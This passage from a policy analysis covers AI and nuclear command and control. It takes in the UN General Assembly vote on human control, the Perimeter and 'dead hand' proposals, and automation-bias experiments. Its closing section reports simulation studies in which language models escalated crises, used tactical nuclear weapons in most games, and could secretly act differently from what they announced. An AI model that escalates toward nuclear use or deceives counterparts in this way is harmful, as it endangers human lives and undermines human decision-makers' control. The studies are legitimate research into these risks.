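On the same day, the Assembly passed its regular resolution supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. The resolution received almost the same number of votes in favour as the AI text, but five times as many against. In the committee, Japan opposed the treaty resolution but only abstained on the AI text, while Switzerland abstained on the treaty resolution and supported the AI text. Some governments that reject a ban on nuclear weapons were evidently willing to support, or at least not oppose, a demand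 for human control over them.

### Why supporters of the principle voted no

The United States, Britain, France and Russia all say that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, yet they voted against a resolution demanding it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the reasons governments gave, none of which is an objection to the principle of human control.

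France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems. This is accurate, since the only benefits the text mentions concern disarmament, such as better ways to verify it. It does not mention that AI might prevent a false alarm. Japan gave a similar reason for abstaining. Switzerland also thought the text should have explained better how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war, but still voted in favour. The omission is a fair criticism of the drafting, but not an obvious reason to reject the whole resolution.

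Russia said it was premature to discuss the subject in the Assembly before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Waiting for them would let those states decide when everyone else may begin. Kimball complained in July 2026 that they had still not held sustained talks, so other countries could be waiting a long time.

China abstained, but Mennesson and Harjani describe its reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan objected instead that the resolution missed risks outside NC3 and overlooked differences in how states manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them. The concern about disclosure is understandable from a country that sees secrecy as protection against a larger neighbour, but Pakistan's point about other risks would be a reason to broaden the resolution rather than weaken it.

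Mennesson and Harjani give no reason for India's abstention. In ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), two Indian analysts argue that India has to keep pace with two nuclear-armed neighbours and must avoid "doctrinal rigidity", though they see little sign that it will automate nuclear command soon. This is their assessment, not the government's explanation. Less than three months after abstaining, India told the Conference on Disarmament that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that this statement and the resolution share the same basic conviction, so it is very unlikely that India abstained because it rejected the principle.

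The separate votes on individual paragraphs support the same conclusion. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* gives results for only two paragraphs. The preamble's description of AI's technical failings got 94 votes in the committee, 21 fewer than the whole text. Switzerland abstained on it because it seemed to confuse general digital risks with those specific to AI and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Paragraph 4 only put the subject on the next agenda, but seven states still opposed it in the committee and eight in the Assembly.

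Neither body voted separately on the demand for human control, so the record does not show whether the four governments would have accepted it on its own. They were probably objecting to states without nuclear weapons telling them what to do, and to possibly having to explain their systems to those states.

The four governments differed on the UN's role. That day the Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia opposed it, and the American delegation warned of a "global governance regime" for AI. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. They seem to have objected to the narrower resolution's text, or to the Assembly's involvement in nuclear command, rather than to UN discussion of military AI in general.

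Mexico had already made concessions during the negotiations. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the draft had given up much of its original ambition on disarmament and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland praised the same changes for making the text more focused and balanced. The concessions may have won votes among non-nuclear states, but they did not win over any nuclear-armed state.

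### What happened in 2026

The NPT review conference in New York was the next large meeting at which non-nuclear states could press the P5. Partway through, an editorial in Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) said the meeting had so far reflected the conflicts outside it, "as expected". The conference works by consensus and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, so no proposal on AI could become a commitment by the whole membership.

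The national reports to the conference were more useful. In them, Russia, France and the United States affirmed human control, as the Assembly had requested in paragraph 2, but did not explain how they would put it into practice. Of the three, only Russia had not made such a pledge about nuclear weapons before, and it did so five months after voting against the resolution. The resolution may have encouraged Russia's pledge, but so may other nuclear powers' earlier pledges.

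In June, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days under the broader resolution to discuss military AI in general. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls this the first such meeting under UN auspices. The UN's disarmament office was to summarise the discussion for the Assembly's autumn session, whose provisional agenda also included the item on nuclear command. It is unclear whether the sponsors proposed a second resolution on nuclear command that autumn, or how states voted if they did.

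The subject came up again in New York on 4 December, at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty's 75 parties warned that AI could make nuclear weapons more dangerous if states used it for command or early warning, and they asked the nuclear powers to keep humans in control. According to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), all nine nuclear powers boycotted the meeting. Another 72 countries attended as signatories or observers. The parties also said it was imperative to end reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines immediately, so their call for human control was part of a programme that the nuclear powers reject.

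### From a demand to a binding rule

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, even when the Assembly "demands" something. A treaty would bind the states that joined it, and both Kimball and the Rome Declaration have called for a binding agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. Governments have more experience with a related problem, autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated.

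*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The negotiators agreed early on that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because a machine cannot be accountable. They have found it much harder to agree on what that responsibility requires. In 2025, Austria and Pakistan argued that existing humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States replied that human control and judgement were useful guidance, not legal requirements. Governments also disagreed over which weapons any new rules should cover. A treaty on nuclear command would face similar arguments about the meaning of control, and the secrecy of the systems would make agreement harder still.

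The Geneva group decides by consensus, so a few states can block a result. Bruun and colleagues point out that supporters of new rules could move to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or negotiate outside the UN. Campaigners and sympathetic governments went outside the UN for the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

This route is much less promising for nuclear command. Many countries that joined the landmine treaty had mines to destroy, but a country without nuclear weapons has no launch decision to keep under human control. The main exceptions are allies that take part in the American warning system, such as Canada, which is part of NORAD, and Denmark, which has a US radar in Greenland. Either could in principle accept limits on AI in the parts it helps to run, though probably not against American wishes.

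States have already tried this approach with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Some supporters hope such a treaty will gradually shape the law for all states. Pakistan told the First Committee in 2025 that it does not consider itself bound by the treaty and that the treaty contributes nothing to customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice. A binding rule on human control would therefore need at least some nuclear-armed states to accept it.

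### Can a resolution its targets reject change anything?

Critics can reasonably say that resolution 80/23 changes nothing. It has no legal force, deadline, budget or way to check compliance, and every state with nuclear weapons either opposed it or abstained. The ORF analysts consider it constructive but limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

Mennesson and Harjani reply that imposing direct constraints on nuclear-armed states was never realistic. In their view, the resolution creates an expectation about responsible conduct and a platform where all states can discuss it. They also take the opposition of four of the P5 as a sign that those governments thought even a non-binding text could establish such expectations.

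The argument about expectations is persuasive. Before December 2025, a non-nuclear government could only compare each nuclear power's conduct with that power's own statements. Now it can also cite a standard that 118 states support, and ask why Russia or the United States has not explained how it puts human control into practice. But the "platform" is an agenda item, and the votes against are weaker evidence than Mennesson and Harjani suggest. A government risks very little by opposing an Assembly resolution. In the same committee session, the United States opposed a group of experts on disarmament verification, citing the expense, while saying that it shared the goal.

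Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the 2017 Nobel peace laureate, said the December conference had affected the nuclear powers even though they stayed away. She cited a new British inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law for victims of nuclear explosions, both from around the time of the meeting. The timing alone does not show that the conference caused either decision, and looking after people harmed by past tests is a much smaller step for a government than opening its command system to outside questions.

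The vote may even have done some harm, because it left four nuclear powers on record against a text whose main demand they say they already meet, and a suspicious rival could cite that as evidence of bad faith. The sponsors could reduce this risk by acknowledging that AI might improve early warning and by asking for a separate vote on paragraph 1. France, Britain and the United States could then support human control without endorsing the rest of the resolution. If they still voted no, they would have to give a different reason.

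## The case for automation and national discretion

Almost nobody argues that a machine should be free to start a nuclear war. People who want more AI in nuclear systems, or fewer international limits on it, make three independent arguments. Some say software can give leaders more information in the few minutes they have, some say automatic retaliation would deter an attack, and some say each state should decide for itself how its people control its weapons. The US government accepts the first and third arguments, but in 2024 the general in charge of its nuclear forces ruled out an automatic launch system.

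### Better information and more time

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, made the official case for AI to military computer specialists in Omaha in October 2024. In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, he said advanced AI would give the United States "decision advantage", meaning faster and better decisions than its adversaries. He also expected superior technology to make adversaries less sure of their own calculations and so less likely to attack.

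Much of the speech was about ordinary problems with data. Staff still typed information into systems by hand, agencies stored it in incompatible formats, and new software took a long time to get approved. In a crisis, leaders could therefore receive incomplete or contradictory reports. Cotton wanted machines to take over the manual work, and said his command was developing "human-led decision support tools" for complex situations with little time. Automating the manual work is hard to object to, because an officer who copies figures between screens is in the loop but is more likely to add a mistake than to catch one.

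Cotton said the military must never let AI make the decisions, and he called for research on how errors might cascade from one AI model to others, on unexpected behaviour, and on AI that enters nuclear decisions indirectly. Two months earlier, he had told reporters that Strategic Command had no plans for an automated launch system like the one in the film *WarGames*, according to The Washington Times (2024). His successor's March 2026 statement, which Kimball quotes, linked the command's use of AI to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. Cotton did not say how many minutes AI would save or how many false alarms it would prevent, so the advantage he described was a reasonable expectation he had not yet shown to be true.

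Soviet engineers took the argument further. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that the designers of the Oko early-warning satellites first planned an automatic channel and a visual one that let operators judge the situation for themselves, but later removed the visual one. The chief designers reasoned that highly qualified specialists had written the algorithm and kept testing and improving it, whereas an operator had less training and might be in a poor emotional state. This is a serious argument, since specialists can spend years working out how to judge a warning that an operator would have to judge in minutes. But Oko produced the false alarm of September 1983, and Petrov, an operator, realised that the system was wrong.

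Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article for the Texas National Security Review, tries to separate the sensible uses of AI from the reckless ones. Herbert Lin, a security and technology researcher at Stanford, considers it absurd to let AI decide on a launch and uncontroversial to let a word processor complete a sentence in a report on missile parts. For everything in between, he says a use is less risky if:

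- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- companies already do something similar;
- people have enough time to review the output;
- there is a clear right answer to compare it with;
- the rest of the system can keep working without the AI;
- an independent safeguard can limit the damage if the AI fails.

Software that predicts which part of a missile will wear out next does well on Lin's criteria. Airlines and factories use similar programs, a mechanic can inspect the part, and the crew can return to the old maintenance schedule if the program fails. Software that recommends a response to an incoming attack does badly. The stakes are extremely high, businesses have no similar software, the president has only minutes to review the advice, and there is no known right answer to compare it with. Lin thinks AI is poorly suited to judging an adversary's intent, and he would rather use it to choose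 targets in advance than during a war. His criteria therefore give little support to the decision aids that Cotton wanted for urgent situations, when there would be little time to check their advice.

Lin says nobody can put the six criteria on a common scale, and he advises policymakers to have more confidence in a use of AI if it meets more of the criteria. That advice could mislead policymakers, because a use of AI might meet five criteria and fail only the one on the consequences of a mistake. If a mistake could start a nuclear war, meeting the other five should not count for much.

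He also argues that AI could strengthen human control. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously checks the people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, drug misuse or security violations. AI could sort through this information and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help identify people at the entrance to a weapons site, for example by the way they walk. A complete ban on AI in the nuclear enterprise would rule out these uses along with the dangerous ones.

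Kimball replies that AI may look attractive because it processes more information more quickly, but that the faster pace could endanger human oversight of the key decisions and the plans behind them. One of Lin's own examples supports Kimball. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working US warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin thinks an AI that merged all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the tape as a real attack, because a realistic exercise produces exactly the same data. Somebody had to look beyond the sensor data to discover the mistake.

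This answer is an argument against using AI to assess attacks under time pressure, but it hardly applies to using AI for maintenance, personnel checks or planning that staff have time to review. Few campaigners oppose those uses, and no existing pledge forbids them.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Automatic retaliation is a much bolder idea because the software would act as well as advise. The Soviet Union took it furthest because its leaders feared "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could respond. From Leonid Brezhnev's time onwards, they feared that American missiles could do this within minutes, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page by David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet system.

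Russia's normal command system, Kazbek, depends on a few people being alive and able to communicate. Ryabikhin writes that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase that can send a code permitting the use of nuclear weapons, and that command posts need the code from at least two of the three. Perimeter is a backup in case an attack destroys Kazbek and the ordinary command links of the missile forces, navy and air force.

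Official sources confirm little about Perimeter. Russia's defence ministry says the missile forces introduced it in 1986, and their commander confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet air force and has held research posts in Moscow, says other claims about it come from rumours, mostly in Western media.

In the usual account of Perimeter, sensors detect the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of nuclear explosions and, if the leadership is silent, command missiles broadcast a launch order to the surviving silos and submarines. Descriptions differ on whether a person must act before the command missiles launch. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz agree with Depp and Scharre that a junior official receives the authority to launch. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), Lowther and McGiffin say that a loss of contact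 causes the command missiles to launch, and they do not mention an official. Ryabikhin cites an unconfirmed claim that Perimeter's central software uses AI, but Schwartz and Horowitz class Perimeter with older systems that follow fixed rules.

Perimeter is often the first example in arguments for automatic retaliation, but it is weak evidence that such retaliation deters anyone, because Moscow kept it top secret for many years and a system cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Its main value may have been to reassure Soviet leaders. It is also dangerous. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled three ways the United States and Russia might stumble into nuclear war, and one begins with Perimeter wrongly detecting an attack.

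### An American dead hand

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States consider something similar (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). They began with the time a president would have to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but a submarine's missile takes about 15 minutes, and an engineer they quoted thought a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. Stealthy cruise missiles could also destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them. An adversary who believed that Washington could not respond in time might be tempted to strike.

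They considered three other options. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for instance by moving its land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could put missiles close to its adversaries' borders, so that they faced the same danger and had a reason to negotiate. Under the fourth option, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, pick the response that fitted it and direct the forces. They pointed out that this would go further than Perimeter, because the system would choose a response based on its own assessment of the attack.

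The 2019 article was more cautious than its title. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the country "may need" such a system, called AI "no panacea", and admitted that a program cannot practise nuclear war repeatedly, the way one had practised the board game Go. They mainly wanted the government to face the shrinking time for launch decisions, and cared less about which option it chose.

By March 2024 they were more insistent and had a more detailed design. Soon after an election, the president would work with advisers to choose a response to each possible attack. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and, during an attack, show the president the closest of those earlier choices. In automatic mode, the system itself would match the attack to a choice and authorise the response. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary. To guard against error,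 several algorithms of different design would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment. If they disagreed, a person would be brought in.

Lowther and McGiffin's best point is that presidents are badly prepared. A president would have less than ten minutes to choose a response and, they say, does not take part in the exercises that would provide some practice. A choice made calmly in peacetime could well be better than one made for the first time during an attack. But regular exercises, which they also suggest, would provide most of this benefit without a dead hand, and the manual mode would provide the rest.

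They say their design avoids giving decision-making authority to AI because the president has already picked the responses. In automatic mode, however, the software would still decide whether an attack was real and which scenario it most resembled, which are the questions people get wrong in a false alarm. The rule about disagreement helps only in some cases. People would have to settle any disagreement between the algorithms in the same few minutes the system was supposed to save, and the algorithms would probably agree if they all received the same convincing false data, as with the training tape in 1979.

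A rebuttal in War on the Rocks, which had published the proposal, called an autonomous command system "a recipe for disaster". It argued that Lowther and McGiffin had misjudged the threat and expected too much of automation. Cotton dismissed the *WarGames* comparison at the Strategic Command briefing less than five months after their second article, so they had evidently not persuaded the people who would run the system.

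Lowther and McGiffin's own first option, relying on forces that can retaliate after an attack, may be the best reply to their case for automation. Missile submarines are very hard to find, so the United States would not have to decide within six minutes. Someone would still have to give the order if the leaders were dead, but a government can prepare successors and protected command posts for that. The case for automatic retaliation is stronger for a country if few of its weapons would survive a first strike and an enemy could easily kill its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz think some leaders in that position might see automation as a way to deter an attack.

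### Would an automatic threat work?

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for defence. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warned that an aggressor could also use it. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike on any NATO country that came to help, NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite Russia's own destruction. The threat would be more credible if a computer controlled the launch, because fear of retaliation would not stop it. A leader who hands the decision to a computer is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other driver can swerve.

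Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets, in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other Russian AI will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO's attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed Putin's orders. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should join a NATO attack anyway.

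| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the expected chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | None (about 39 percent in both versions) |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
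| Effect on the expected chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant effect |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. Respondents who read about the automated threat were told explicitly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence for the later experiments because a real system might allow someone to override it. In the second experiment, the effect on willingness to back down was too uncertain to count as a finding.

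The politicians' answers are the hardest to explain. They thought Russia was no more likely to carry out an automated threat than a non-automated one, but they were still less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the machine, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. According to the magazine article, automation made the threats more credible, but this is true only of the two public samples and not of the politicians, whose views probably matter more in a real crisis.

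These results are modest evidence of a real temptation to automate. The sample of politicians was small and the crisis was hypothetical. Respondents knew that Putin had switched the system on, whereas a real government would not know whether he was bluffing. In the first experiment, 42 to 47 percent of the public still supported defying him. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and they did not test the defensive claim that a dead hand would deter a nuclear attack on the country that owns it.

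Campaigners can also use these results, which give a reason why a leader might want automated launch. Sceptics dismiss the pledges as a ban on something nobody wants. An automated threat only works if the other side knows about it, so a leader who had promised human control, as Russia did in 2026, would have to break that promise in public. Doing so would hurt the leader politically, but it would not necessarily stop one who was already invading a neighbour, and the open breach might even make the threat more frightening.

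### Who should set the terms

A government can oppose automatic launch and also oppose international rules about it. Russia objects to terms that international law does not define, such as "meaningful human control", and the United States objects to a "global governance regime" for AI. Both countries voted against resolution 80/23 on nuclear command.

Russia's objection has some force, because a government that accepts a vague term cannot know what others will later say it agreed to. Russia gave a legal reason, but it may also have a practical one. Its engineers may still think, as the designers of Oko did, that removing an operator can make a warning system more reliable. If so, other states could use the term "meaningful human control" to condemn a design that Russia considers safe.

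Lin makes a better argument for national discretion, though not on Russia's behalf. He says the risk of AI in a command system depends on the forces it controls. A false alarm is more dangerous for a country that might launch its silo missiles on warning than for one that keeps its weapons on submarines and can wait, so the same rule could be too strict for one country and too lax for another. Saltini also found that the P5 approach AI differently because of their doctrines, military cultures and relations between soldiers and politicians. Lin doubts that governments could verify an agreement on AI, so he puts more faith in each state restraining itself.

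Competition is probably another reason for the United States. Cotton told his audience in Omaha that the country was ahead of its adversaries in AI and had to extend its lead. A government that believes this has little desire to negotiate limits with them.

The United States seems to accept undefined terms when it can interpret them itself, though. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The political declaration on military AI that the Biden administration promoted used words such as "responsible" and "appropriate", and left each state to decide what they meant. Lin thinks phrases like "meaningful human control" are useful even without a firm definition because they make governments ask exactly what the people in the system are supposed to do. The lack of a definition is also a reason to negotiate one, as Jiang proposed for the United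 States and China.

The campaigners' best answer is that they have often asked for much less than a common rule. Resolution 80/23, for instance, urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish their own policies and does not impose a shared definition of control. National differences are a good reason not to impose one technical standard, but they are not a reason for a government to withhold a general description of how its own people stay in control.

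### Does AI matter as much as the command system?

A published summary of Saltini's study includes a more sceptical view, possibly from a different writer, which is awkward for both sides. People already make nuclear decisions with information that computers have processed, so AI changes things only by degree. On this view, having a human in the loop guarantees nothing, and the basic design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than how advanced the software is.

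Petrov relied on an assumption about what a real attack would look like when he judged the alarm false. An officer whose training had stressed a small surprise strike on the leadership might have looked at the same screen and reported an attack. Sceptics argue that an operator who cannot reach Petrov's conclusion is no help, and that whether operators can reach it depends partly on what the organisation has taught them to expect.

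If this is right, governments could reduce the danger more by changing their nuclear forces than by arguing about AI. Lin gives the example of eliminating silo-based missiles, which would remove the pressure to launch them on warning, although he does not say whether the United States should do it. Kimball also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, so the sceptic and the campaigners agree on this point. Such changes would also weaken Lowther and McGiffin's case, which depends on a president having to respond within minutes.

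The claim that AI differs from earlier automation only in degree is less convincing. Engineers can trace how a conventional program reached its output but, as Lin points out, they generally cannot do so for an advanced machine-learning system. After the false alarm of 1979, investigators could identify the training tape as the cause. If a large trained model raised a false alarm, they might never find out why, and could not be sure they had prevented another.

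## Whether a human who decides on AI advice is in control

The nuclear powers have promised that a person will make the launch decision, but a person who approves whatever a program recommends adds no protection. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a set of slides for a Pugwash meeting, Lin notes that many countries have committed to keeping a human in the loop, and asks what "in the loop" means given how information reaches the president. A reasonable test is whether the person can notice that the advice is wrong and is free to reject it. No leader is known to have decided on a nuclear strike with AI advice, so the evidence on whether people notice and reject wrong advice comes from past false alarms, experiments and simulated crises.

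### Two false alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow, when the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes a siren, a screen flashing "launch" and an alert at the system's highest level of confidence. The rules required Petrov to report the attack up the chain of command at once. Instead he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a missile in flight.

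Petrov expected a real attack to be much larger, and, as Nazir and Imtiaz point out, he also understood how the satellites worked and knew they could fail. He passes the test because he noticed the error and rejected the warning, although he had to depart from the rules to do so.

Nazir and Imtiaz think Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had reported an attack. That goes too far, because his superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and nobody knows what they would have done. His case cannot show how often other officers would do what he did. His reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack if the United States had begun a war with a small strike.

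The American false alarm of 9 November 1979 is less famous but perhaps more instructive. A training tape made screens at NORAD and the Pentagon show a large Soviet attack on its way. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the data coming directly from the satellites and radars, found no sign of missiles, and concluded within minutes that the warning was false.

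Petrov's reasoning would not have helped the American officers, because the tape showed the kind of massive attack that he thought would begin a real war. They got it right because they could check sensors that the tape had not affected. An officer with neither Petrov's knowledge nor a separate source of data would have had to rely on the screen alone. Nazir and Imtiaz worry that AI will put officials in this position. In their example, an official learns from a deep-learning model that a launch is 94 percent probable but cannot reconstruct how the model produced that figure.

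### Experiments on automation bias

There have been too few false alarms to show how people usually treat a machine's advice, so researchers have run experiments. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries (the P5, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Sweden). The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

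Participants had to judge from details such as the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

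Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Their reliance on AI varied with their background in it, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers on the AI's advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate their understanding.

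The upper end of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The study also measured switching, which is not the same as automation bias, because a participant who corrected a mistake on good advice used the AI well.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring the bias itself. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes using the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

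| | West Point cadets | Young, university-educated public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which participants switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switching when the adviser, AI or human, was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switching when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

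The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into a mistake. They also paid attention to how well the AI had been tested, which the public hardly did. This is encouraging. In the earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn had justified surveying the public partly because they saw no reason for people who do this work in the armed forces to perform differently. The cadets did, so results from the general public may overstate how often trained officers would defer to a machine.

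It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task in practice, where the public scored close to what guessing would produce. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But the public took the test in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and people who choose a military academy may differ from other students in ways the survey did not measure.

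Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and so had nothing to reject. Four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each should have received it about 524 times, close to the 516 rounds that Kahn and colleagues count. They also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

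### How closely this resembles nuclear command

The aircraft task is a fair model of one part of the warning process, because the participants, like Petrov, had to judge quickly whether something on a screen was hostile. It does not represent a president's decision well. A president would confer with advisers first and might have to judge an adversary's intentions, which can't be checked against a visible feature such as wing shape.

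The stakes were also trivial. Cadets earned extra credit worth 0.1 percent of their course for completing the survey, and wrong answers harmed no one. Fear might make a real officer more careful, or less able to resist a confident recommendation.

Another difference suggests that the experiment understates the danger. Its AI was wrong about half the time, and no armed force would install a warning system that performed so badly. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has watched a system give the right answer for ten years has good reason to trust it and little practice in catching its mistakes. The officer would also have heard that the system was well tested, an assurance that made cadets almost twice as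 likely to switch.

The experiment covered only cases in which people acted on bad advice, so it could not measure how often people miss a danger because the software raised no alert. Such misses would matter if a model misclassified a real attack as a sensor fault.

Accidents in conventional war show that crews can trust a machine too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of the American Patriot air-defence missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame the established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Requiring officers always to distrust the machine would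 not have made the Vincennes accident less likely.

A case from spring 2026 was closer to nuclear decision-making because it involved an intelligence report. During the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces began planning to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) that the intelligence was false and that AI had helped produce it. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an analyst had misidentified the cargo, and the account comes from four anonymous sources.

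The false report led to preparations to board a nuclear power's ship even though an analyst and the officers who planned the operation were in the loop. The United States did not board the ship, so the system as a whole stopped the error before it caused a confrontation. But planning an interception takes longer than the few minutes a president would have after a missile warning. Agahi cites a worse outcome from the same war, the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. She presents it as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

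### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

How much a person's deference to an AI matters depends on what the AI would advise. The first tests of language models in simulated military crises were discouraging. In *Escalation risks from language models in military and diplomatic decision-making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models were significantly more aggressive and that their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was presented.

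In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London argues that most such studies were too simple to show how a model behaves as a crisis develops. He had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The fictional countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

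On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action, and then privately chose their actual one, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe by "accident", and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

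At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Each model reached the following levels in its own games:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

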